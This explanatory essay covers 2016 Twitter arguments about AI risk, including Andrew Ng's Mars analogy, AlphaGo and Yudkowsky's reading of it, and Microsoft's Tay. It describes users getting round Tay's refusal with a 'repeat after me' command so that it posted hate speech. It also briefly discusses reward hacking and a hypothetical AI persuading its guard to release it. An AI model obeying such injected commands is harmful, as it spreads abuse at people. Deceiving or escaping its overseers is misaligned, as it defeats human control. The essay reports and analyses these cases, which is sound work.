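# AI risk on Twitter in 2016: AlphaGo, Tay and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

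## What was the dispute over AI risk at the start of 2016, and how did Twitter carry it?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm, from an accident with a household robot to human extinction. Three events in 2016 gave people arguing about it on Twitter something specific to discuss. Between 9 and 15 March, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. On 23 March, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, then withdrew it within a day because it was posting abuse. On 21 June, researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how AI systems cause accidents and how to prevent them.

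AlphaGo, Tay and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" all concerned machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. People disagreed about which harms from such software mattered. Present-day harms, such as bias, harassment and lost privacy, come from AI already in use. Long-term risk is harm from future AI far more capable than the systems of 2016, including the loss of human control over it.

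### Three positions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held that long-term AI risk deserved work now. They worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had made this worry famous. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (OphilaDros, 2015), a March 2015 thread on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, collected reactions to Ng, a prominent sceptic ("UFAI" is "unfriendly AI"). One commenter explained MIRI's view that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, so nobody should be confident that there is enough time to solve the problem. The argument also doesn't depend on AI being malicious. Another commenter located the danger in a gap between what programmers value and what their program pursues.

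Many machine learning researchers thought the problem too remote to work on. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, was the most quotable of them. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, took a milder view. According to a commenter in the same thread, he thought that human-level AI was not near, that important issues would arise once it was, and that until then people should discuss those issues but not act on them. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, described the same attitude at four White House symposia that summer. Researchers kept insisting that the talks should cover only short-term issues, but when they described their own work, they raised control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought also mattered for advanced AI.

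Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, objected on other grounds. In a New York Times opinion piece in June 2016, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she called the alarm about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The problems she meant were sexism, racism and other discrimination built into the algorithms that classify people. Warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. In a passage that the blog Boing Boing reproduced, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, who perhaps had little else to fear from AI. For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here".

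Unlike Crawford's argument, Ng's depends on when superintelligence might arrive. But both complained that worrying about superintelligence was a distraction, Crawford from discrimination and Ng from lost jobs. Surveys are better evidence of how many researchers held each view than the opinions of a few famous people.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In his best-known contribution, Ng told the news site Fusion that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The interview is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) reposted its opening on Robohub under the same title on 27 February 2015, so the remark was a year old when AlphaGo played Lee.

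Ng granted that settlers on a crowded Mars might one day die of pollution and need help. But he thought that was hundreds of years away, and evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands. He argued that nobody could do productive work on such distant problems now, which is a separate question from whether the danger is serious.

Ng's evidence that human-level AI was far off came from machine translation. Systems like Baidu's had "read" nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must use a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need ideas nobody yet had. He gave this argument when asked whether forty more years of progress might produce sentient AI, and the interviewer remarked that it did not answer the question.

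The interviewer had a point, because the translation example is good evidence that something was missing in 2015 but no evidence of how long it would take to find. Ng came close to conceding this himself. Writing on the question-and-answer site Quora in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he repeated the comparison ("We haven't even landed on the planet yet!") and saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity. He noted that nearly all the value of current methods came from supervised learning, which requires people to label the data first. He said everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough beyond that, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". That is hard to reconcile with "hundreds of years", and it is more or less MIRI's premise.

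On LessWrong, critics complained that Ng's analogy between AI risk and overpopulation on Mars assumed its conclusion. Working on Martian overpopulation would be absurd because several other things have to happen first, but whether the same is true of AI was the point in dispute. A defender replied that Ng had said only that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which seemed accurate. One sceptic compared the worry to early humans refusing fire until someone had proved it safe, and someone replied that fire does not improve its own functioning. Conn pointed out that overpopulation is already a problem on Earth and asked why we shouldn't solve it now and spare Mars. Her reply works only if the same solution addresses both AI's current faults and its future dangers. Yudkowsky answered Ng in a tweet.

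Ng kept using the line. On 9 March 2016, hours after AlphaGo's first win, he told a conference in San Francisco that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He added that he did not mind other people starting committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

### What fitted into a tweet

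That sentence is 81 characters long. A tweet in 2016 could hold 140, so the comparison fit with room for a link, but the argument about translation was too long.

Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, explained in a tweet on 5 January 2016 that the company had chosen its character limit to fit inside a single 160-character phone message (*Accessible version of A screenshot-tweet by Twitter's Jack Dorsey*, 2016). He also noted that users were getting round the limit by posting pictures of text, as he did in that tweet. Reporters had just learned of a plan to allow 10,000 characters. On 18 March, three days after the AlphaGo match ended, Dorsey put a stop to speculation about the change by saying on television that the limit was "a good constraint for us", according to Fortune (2016).

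Other features affected who saw a tweet. Hashtags, which were keywords with # in front, grouped tweets by subject. A retweet shared someone's tweet with the retweeter's followers, and a quote tweet added a comment. A reply that opened with a username reached only that user and people who followed both the user and the writer, as Fortune (2016) explained, unless the writer put a full stop before the name. Two researchers could therefore argue in public while few people saw it, but a one-line verdict from either of them went to all of that researcher's followers.

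Evidence took up space too. A photo used 24 of the 140 characters. In May, Twitter's *Coming soon* (2016) announced that pictures, quote tweets and the usernames in replies would stop counting. Farber's *The Way You Tweet Is About To Change* (2016) gave 19 September as the starting date for pictures and quote tweets, too late for AlphaGo, Tay or "Concrete Problems". Links that users typed or pasted still counted after that, according to Twitter's *Doing more with 140 characters* (2016).

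Some people still wrote at length by chaining tweets into threads. The programmer David Reid defended the practice in a December 2016 tweet, reproduced on the blog Deciphering Glyph: "Threads are being used to say things which might not otherwise be said." But most sustained argument about AI risk happened elsewhere, and people used Twitter to link to it, which did not guarantee a discussion. The writer John Herrman told Nieman Lab (2015) that even a post making "argument after argument" would get a response something like "yea AGREE" on Twitter and Facebook.

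Facebook had room for long posts with the replies gathered underneath, and the owner of a page could remove a nuisance. LessWrong had been the natural place to discuss AI risk, with a shared vocabulary and a habit of point-by-point reply, but it was declining. Its prominent writers had left, many for their own blogs, and around the end of 2015 the post *LessWrong 2.0* tried to organise a joint return. It cannot have worked very well, because Salamon (2016) made a similar appeal in November 2016, in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, which drew 365 comments. The long arguments were therefore scattered across several sites throughout 2016.

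### What people tweeted about AI

The closest thing to a census of AI talk on Twitter is *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), a study by two computer scientists at Arizona State University that compared general users with experts. For the general users, they searched four hashtags (#ai, #artificialintelligence, #machinelearning and #bigdata) and kept about 200,000 tweets after removing duplicates, all from February 2017. For the experts, they started with 100 known names and expanded the list through the accounts those people followed. They kept users whose biographies contained AI vocabulary and no words from politics, business or news. They measured emotion with LIWC, a program that counts words from preset lists.

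| | General users | Users classed as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | about 33,000 | 9,851 |
| Positive emotion score | 0.82 | 3.25 |
| Negative emotion score | 0.248 | 0.60 |
| Tweets naming another user | 11.45% | 67.57% |
| Leading topic of AI tweets | effects of automation on the future (37%) | technical work on AI systems (25%) |

Experts and general users both wrote about AI in mostly positive words. Manikonda and Kambhampati stress that experts were more negative than general users, and the experts' raw negative score was indeed higher. But their positive score was also higher, about four times the general users', so their overall balance was more positive. The peer-reviewed version, Manikonda and Kambhampati's *Tweeting AI* (2018), reports the same scores but describes the lay public as more positive.

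The figures for naming other users are less reliable. If two thirds of expert tweets named somebody, the median expert tweet must name at least one user, but the study's table gives a median of zero. It also gives a mean of 0.54 for experts, against 0.63 for general users. These numbers cannot all describe the same tweets, so there is little support for the conclusion that experts talked to one another more. The choice of experts also affected the findings on retweets. An earlier version of the study, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), used 30 "AI influencers" from an IBM list, including Musk, and found that general users' tweets were more likely to be retweeted. The version with 9,851 experts found the opposite.

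The software sorted the AI tweets into six topics: automation, industry applications, technical aspects of building models, daily news, conferences, and one that the researchers named "Myths & rise of AI". The last comes closest to long-term risk, but its typical words are "data", "myths", "automation", "machines" and "rise". None of the six topics' word lists includes "superintelligence", "control", "safety" or "extinction". "Elon" appears under industry applications, next to "google" and "robots". A separate analysis of which words appear near each other found "killer" near "robots" in the experts' tweets and "rogue" near it in the general users'. In the 2018 version, the general users' word is "ban". The researchers interpret this as a call to ban robots before they take over society, but one neighbouring word is weak evidence for that.

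Long-term risk was therefore not a leading theme in this sample, though that is weak evidence about 2016. The tweets were posted eleven months after the AlphaGo match and eight months after "Concrete Problems". Selecting tweets by hashtag also skews the sample. The most common occupations among the general users were manager, entrepreneur and consultant, and someone joking about killer robots has no reason to add #bigdata. Counting words also scores a sarcastic "great" as positive, and it could not distinguish Ng's position from Yudkowsky's if both used the same words.

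The earlier version has an appendix on Reddit, a forum site without Twitter's length limit. Topics the researchers considered technical made up 72.1% of the posts there, and just over half of all posts were questions. The researchers suggest that the freedom to write at length may explain the difference from Twitter. Their choice of posts may also explain it, because they took them from three sections devoted to AI, machine learning and data science, where people go for technical talk.

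The New York Times provides better evidence for the years before AlphaGo. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched its articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and paid three people to read each of more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, which agrees with the mood on Twitter. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, though this is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and one reader's vote was enough to count a mention. A classifier trained on the same labels found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. Fast and Horvitz could detect this trend because they asked their readers specifically about loss of control. Manikonda and Kambhampati used software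 to identify themes without specifying them in advance, and a worry voiced in a few hundred tweets out of 200,000 was unlikely to be among the six themes it found.

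## What did AlphaGo's victory change in the argument?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. It won the first three games, which settled the match, lost the fourth on 13 March and won the fifth two days later. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put the audience at more than 200 million. After the first win he tweeted "#AlphaGo WINS!!!! We landed it on the moon", according to the reference list of *Us vs. Them* (2017), an interview study of reactions to the match.

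Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so no computer can check them all. AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One network learned from the games of human experts which moves were plausible. AlphaGo then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and its training reinforced the strategies that won. Another network learned to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves and replies, a method called tree search, and used the networks to follow only the promising lines. It then played the move that seemed most likely to win.

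### Was AlphaGo ten years early?

On 9 March, Elon Musk congratulated DeepMind in a tweet, which Teslarati's *Elon Congratulates Google AI for Game Victory Over Human* (2016) reproduced. He added, "Many experts in the field thought AI was 10 years away from achieving this."

Rémi Coulom, who designed the strong Go program Crazy Stone, had expected a win like AlphaGo's to take about another decade. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* estimated that if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the world champion in about ten years. But the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) collected shorter estimates in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a blog post from ten days before the match. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go within four years. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told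 Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Brundage and others had also said on Twitter, before DeepMind announced anything, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question, so the ten-year figure rested on a few people's remarks.

The big surprise had come in January, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. In December, Adrian (2015) had posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* on the forecasting site Metaculus. Users' estimate rose from about 20% to 90%. By the eve of the match with Lee, AlphaGo was a modest favourite. On 8 March, forecasters on a similar site, Good Judgment Open, gave it a 65% chance, and Metaculus users gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. Good Judgment Open's *Will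 Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters, far more than the site's usual 160 or so.

Those forecasts show that AlphaGo's win over Lee was not a great shock to people who followed the news. They don't refute Musk, because the experts he meant made their predictions before AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui became public.

Some well-informed people still expected Lee to win. One "superforecaster" (a title for people with outstanding forecasting records) wrote on Good Judgment Open that AlphaGo had only a 5% chance. He argued that Lee was much stronger than Fan, and that chess computers had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Garry Kasparov. Another user replied that DeepMind was unlikely to have chosen a date in March and offered a million-dollar prize if it expected to lose. That was the better argument, because only DeepMind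 knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

Like the superforecaster, Go players leaned towards Lee. In a poll in the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win* (Uberdude, 2016), 80 of 113 voters picked Lee and 23 picked AlphaGo. The AlphaGo count may be too high, because Uberdude congratulated seven people on predicting 4–1 to AlphaGo but the tally now shows twelve, so some votes probably came in late. Lee recalled in 2024, in *8 years later*, that he too had expected an easy victory.

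Brundage also doubted that AlphaGo had broken the trend. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took it from amateur to professional strength. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four.) DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was not obviously ahead of schedule after accounting for hardware, data and effort.

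This is a good reason not to credit the whole jump to a new idea. But Brundage also pointed out that AlphaGo's networks beat every existing program even without tree search, so better hardware can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had drawn the adjusted trend line that would settle the question. The distinction may not be very comforting to people worried about long-term risk, because if a company privately decides to spend heavily on a problem, outsiders who extrapolate from small projects will still be surprised.

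### Two tweets from Yudkowsky

During the match, Yudkowsky answered Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars by tweeting, "It only took 5 months to go from landing one person on Mars to ..." The landing stood for AlphaGo's win over Fan in October, and the overpopulation stood for its success against Lee in March. He quoted the tweet in a long Facebook post, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016).

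The joke is only a partial reply to Ng. AlphaGo didn't show that anyone had found the new ideas Ng thought human-level AI would need. But it was another example of a difficult problem being solved sooner than a leading specialist had expected, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of dates, including Ng's very distant ones.

In the other tweet, written while the first game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky predicted that he would be most surprised "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five". He must have been counting games won, and so meant a 3–2 result, because nobody can win a five-game match by a margin of four. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, and it would have been a coincidence for AlphaGo to have reached almost exactly Lee's level by then. He thought AI was usually either far below people or far above them, and joked that the time when it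 was about as good as the best Go players "was a week in late January".

He was right about the score, but this is weak evidence for the theory, because two equal players would produce a 4–1 or 5–0 result 37.5% of the time. The prediction was also not unusual, since only 21 of the 113 voters in the Go forum's poll chose 3–2 for either side.

How narrow the human range looks depends on the starting point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968 and AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, to May 2017. Go programs therefore took 49 years to reach the top, but only 19 months to get from beating Fan to beating Ke. Yudkowsky's claim holds up much better for the gap between a good professional and a champion than for the one between a beginner and a champion.

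### What Yudkowsky thought the games illustrated

Yudkowsky wrote the Facebook post after the second game and published it during the third. He began with AlphaGo's objective function, the measure of success that a learning system is built to maximise. For AlphaGo this was the chance of winning, so a win by half a point was as good as a win by fifty. DeepMind had not put territory into the objective function, and AlphaGo gave up visible territory whenever that made a win more likely. People had expected a strong program to build a visible lead, as human players like to do. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that a powerful optimiser may discard anything its objective leaves out, even something people had assumed was part of the goal.

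AlphaGo's victory showed that people can mispredict how a program will pursue a goal even when they know exactly what the goal is. The misprediction was harmless in this case, since DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and it won. A related problem is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective function in a way its designers did not intend.

Yudkowsky also argued that people could not evaluate some of AlphaGo's moves. In the second game, professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake. According to Hassabis, about a hundred moves later that stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Yudkowsky argued that if an expert prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, everyone should conclude that the expert misjudged the position. This was partly because AlphaGo searched more moves than a person could, but people also lacked the knowledge to foresee a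 move's effects even after seeing it. He compared them to someone in the 11th century who sees a diagram of an air conditioner, doesn't understand why it would cool a house, and throws it away.

He expected this gap to be wider outside Go, because nobody fully knows the rules of the real world. His example was an AI trying to persuade the person guarding it to let it out. This is the most speculative step in the post, because AlphaGo became strong by playing a huge number of games under rules it could simulate perfectly, and nobody can simulate a human guard like that. The complexity that would keep people from understanding the AI's plan would also make it harder for the AI to find a plan that works.

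Yudkowsky thought the games also showed that someone facing a smarter opponent may not know anything is wrong until the end. He said AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength, since it had been trained against itself and probably had no model of human players. DeepMind's staff, unlike the audience, could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances. During one game they knew it was winning while the commentator Michael Redmond still thought the game was very close. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if the estimate is accurate and somebody looks at it.

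### Game 4

Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant 78th move, which AlphaGo answered with a mistake, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). After the second game, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* had put the probability at only 25%.

Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his post saying that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He had treated the close-looking games as a sign of play too efficient for people to understand, but now he thought they might just be a quirk of AlphaGo's search method. He suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but a few really were stupid. He also admitted that people might be able to find and exploit a machine's flaws for longer than he had thought.

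A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog thought this was an excuse, and that AlphaGo's one loss in five games meant only that it was somewhat better than Lee. Five games are too few to settle that. Later versions were clearly stronger, and Brundage noted in a January 2018 review of his forecasts that no human had beaten AlphaGo in 2017. But a stronger program may still have undiscovered flaws.

The correction mainly weakens the claim that people should always defer to the machine's choice of move. Yudkowsky still thought the claim held for chess, where programs had been far ahead of people for years. The argument about the objective function still holds even if AlphaGo played imperfectly, because it requires only that AlphaGo's objective was to win, regardless of the margin.

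### One big insight, or many small ones?

The part of the post most relevant to long-term risk was about local capability gain, in which one project pulls far ahead of all others through its own insight, without trading components with them. If advanced AI arrives this way, a single project could gain enormous power before anyone else could respond. Yudkowsky had argued for this possibility in a 2008 debate with the economist Hanson, who expected AI developers to share and trade components, so that no project would get very far ahead.

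Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo fitted his side of the debate with Hanson. DeepMind had published its method, yet it had still leapt past the companies that sold Go programs without, as far as he knew, working with any of them. Its earlier Atari program had learned dozens of video games without specialists in each one. When Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2008 that AI companies were not trading components, Hanson had replied that this was because AI was still terrible. AI had improved by 2016, but the companies still weren't trading components.

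Hanson joined the discussion on Facebook and then summarised his view on his blog. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big leap with one product. But he argued that AI with human-level ability at almost every economically important task would be more like a nation, whose progress combines the work of a great many teams, so any single innovation matters much less. He saw AlphaGo as an ordinary example of uneven progress in a narrow product, which didn't show that general AI would develop the same way. He asked Yudkowsky's side for a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI advance in larger and more general leaps. He thought a local takeoff was possible but got too much attention.

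Hanson gave another reason in an April conversation recorded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016). He thought that the brain consists of many modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them.

Hanson's reply is a strong argument against treating AlphaGo as evidence, but it assumes that general intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, which Yudkowsky disputed. Brundage's post gives Hanson some support. Facebook's program and Zen, another Go program, had both improved quickly in the months before the match, reportedly with the help of neural networks, so DeepMind was not the only one with the idea. Go software was also a small industry, and a rich company can overtake teams of one or two people more easily than it can overtake other rich companies.

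Later events supported Yudkowsky's view more. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, learned without any human games, and became arguably the strongest Go player in history, according to Hassabis. Its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, so one general method had replaced a great deal of specialised knowledge. But these are all two-player games in which both sides can see everything, so Hanson's distinction between a product and an economy still stands.

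### How researchers and the public reacted

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, that AlphaGo's methods were mostly decades old, though nobody had combined them in this way or with so much computing power. Researchers had assumed that a program would need to break the board into parts and reason about each, as people do. Russell had hoped they were right, because AI will probably need the same skill in the real world. Instead, AlphaGo showed that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought", and Russell said he was glad it hadn't won 5–0.

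Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further. She told Conn that if combining existing parts could produce such a large advance, general AI might need fewer breakthroughs than people had believed. Her view challenges Ng more directly than Yudkowsky's joke does, because Ng's case depended on ideas that were still missing. It also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of one big insight. But the match didn't show how many breakthroughs remained. Computer scientist Michael Littman's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016) called the victory a relatively narrow achievement.

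The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish told Conn that stirring up fear of future AI distracted people from current problems with bias, security and privacy. Her complaint was close to Crawford's.

Conn was writing partly about a British Science Association poll in which 36% of the British public said that AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity", as quoted in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Conn reported this as 36% fearing that AI "will destroy humanity", which is a stronger claim. In the same poll, 60% expected AI and robots to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. The poll can't show how AlphaGo's victory affected public opinion, because Business Insider India's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported the results on 11 March, before the third game.

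*Us vs. Them* does cover the match, through interviews with 22 people. They tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human, and dreaded that it might become a threat to human existence. The interviews are useful evidence of how some people made sense of the match, but they are too few to show how common the fear was. Neither the poll nor the interviews measured opinion on Twitter.

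### Ten years later

In his March 2026 retrospective, Hassabis repeats the claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade before many experts thought possible. He presents it as the start of a route to scientific discovery and artificial general intelligence, and doesn't discuss the danger of losing control of AI. He concedes that although AlphaGo found a new strategy for Go, a truly inventive AI would have to invent a game as deep as Go.

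Lee also spoke about the anniversary mostly in terms of opportunity. On 9 March 2026 he demonstrated an AI Go model at the hotel where he had played AlphaGo. "Ten years ago, we competed against AI", he said, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. "Now we are entering an era of collaboration."

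## What did people on Twitter take the failure of Microsoft's Tay to show?

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. Tay was a chatbot that imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft's engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and on lines by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). They expected it to pick up more language from its users, and its Twitter profile included the line "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets".

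Within hours, Tay was posting praise of Hitler, Holocaust denial, and racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and took Tay offline after 16 hours. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) puts Tay's output at more than 93,000 tweets, or nearly 100 a minute, too many for anyone to check before they appeared.

On 30 March, Microsoft put Tay back on Twitter by mistake during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that it got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, swamping the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. It also posted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft made the account private and some months later released a successor, Zo, which shut down conversations about politics and religion.

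### What Tay copied and what it produced

Much of the abuse came from a function that made Tay post whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* showed how it worked. A user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, and Tay replied that it didn't comment on such things. The user then gave the command, and Tay posted the remark. Word of the trick spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Users also sent Tay pictures of Hitler to abuse a function that circled a face in a photo and added a caption.

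Tay wrote other offensive tweets without copying what the user had just typed. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay falsely linked him to Hitler. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that Tay made a crude remark about rape after the article's writer teased it for failing to choose between two pop singers.

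BuzzFeed News thought users had fed Tay hate speech until it produced some on its own. But its main examples involve the repeat command, so they don't show that Tay retained anything. The machine learning researcher Stephen Merity, who blogs as Smerity, argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". He found that one seemingly witty reply duplicated a month-old tweet, and thought most of the replies people had noticed, clever or offensive, were near-exact copies of old tweets. If so, the problem was the training data, and Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

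Merity had no inside knowledge of the software, and one duplicate can't settle whether Tay was learning. Microsoft's first statement also supported the view that it was: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, 2016). But the popular account, in which Twitter turned an innocent program into a Nazi in a day, went further than the evidence.

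### Victim or threat

Neff and Nagy, who study communication and technology, wanted to know how Twitter users understood Tay. They searched the hashtags #taytweets, #tayandyou and #tay for tweets posted between 23 March and 6 April, and collected 1,000 comments on Tay's actions and personality from different users. They read these for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, then compared their impressions.

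They found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the people who had corrupted it. Within this group, one user asked why Microsoft should apologise, since Tay had only reflected what people find engaging or funny, while others blamed millennials or compared Tay to Donald Trump. Other people saw Tay as a threat and an early sign of technology escaping human control. One tweet imagined an executive at Cyberdyne, the company that builds the murderous AI Skynet in the *Terminator* films, proposing to open Skynet up to the Internet and asking what was the worst that could happen.

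Neff and Nagy found neither view satisfying. The first assumes that technology is neutral until bad users get hold of it, and the second leaves people hardly any influence over it. They argued that Tay's behaviour came from its design and its users together, which they called "symbiotic agency". The photo captions are a clear example, since Microsoft built the function and users chose the pictures.

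The study reports no share for either theme, so it can't show whether more people pitied Tay or feared it. It also doesn't separate fear from joking, and the Skynet tweet could easily be a joke. Law (2016), in *The Tay Experiment*, reproduced a similar one by Gerry (@geraldmellor), who wrote that Tay had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours "and I'm not at all concerned about the future of AI". The tweet is obviously ironic, but it's unclear how worried Gerry really was.

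That tweet contains none of the three hashtags, so Neff and Nagy's search would have missed it. The search would also have missed the most widely quoted criticism of Microsoft, two tweets by the game developer Zoe Quinn. Neff and Nagy also chose tweets about Tay's actions and personality, which may have left out people who were mainly angry with Microsoft. The study is good evidence that both reactions existed, but it doesn't reliably show what Twitter as a whole thought.

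### Who was to blame?

On 24 March, Microsoft complained of a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's 'Tay' AI bot went wrong* (2016). The next day, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, also described a coordinated attack that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but he apologised and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He said Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", which he didn't specify.

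Quinn, a frequent target of the online harassment campaign Gamergate, posted a screenshot of a sexist insult from Tay. "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me", Quinn tweeted, blaming "content-neutral algorithms". In a second tweet, Quinn wrote that designers in 2016 had failed if they weren't asking "how could this be used to hurt someone". Quinn's complaint was about a present-day harm and didn't depend on how clever Tay was.

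Caroline Sinders, who designed and tested chatbots for a living, argued at length on the blogging site Medium that if users can teach a bot to be racist, the bot has a design flaw (Sinders, 2016, *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*). She wrote that people always look for the point at which a machine breaks, just as they run into walls in video games, and that Twitter had a long history of harassment, so she did not think Tay's users were unusually wicked. Microsoft had prepared careful replies about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a police officer put him in a chokehold, but had not done the same for subjects such as rape or domestic violence.

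The Garner replies damage Microsoft's defence because they show its staff had foreseen that some subjects would cause trouble. Later on the first day, Tay also began giving nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate, which The Washington Post took as a sign that Tay's team had stepped in. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst whom Ingram quoted, suggested some cheap precautions: a list of banned terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days. A list of banned terms would have stopped many of the worst tweets, though it would have missed offensive ones written in ordinary words.

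Alex Champandard, who worked on creative uses of AI, tweeted that blaming bot authors would halt progress in his field. "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" he added. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson reproduced his tweet in a blog post, *Bot authoring is not tool building*. She argued that people use Photoshop to make things of their own, whereas Tay was a single thing that Microsoft had made and invited the public to talk to. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, she said, it would make sense to condemn those customers. Bryson praised Microsoft for accepting responsibility, and said that doing so for a Twitter bot was already established practice.

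Champandard's comparison to Photoshop fits the repeat command best, because the user chose every word. But Photoshop does not publish its users' work to thousands of followers under its maker's name. The comparison doesn't fit the Gervais reply at all, because the user had asked an ordinary question.

Both sides could also point to XiaoIce, a related Microsoft chatbot running in China since 2014. Peter Lee wrote that some 40 million people used it, and presented Tay as a test of whether such a bot would work in "a radically different cultural environment". XiaoIce had caused no comparable scandal. Neff and Nagy describe the two bots' code as functionally similar, so the contrast suggests that Tay's surroundings mattered a great deal. They noted that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter. Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale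 of Two Chatbots*, suggested that censorship protected XiaoIce, because users had to restrain themselves and censors would delete forbidden messages anyway.

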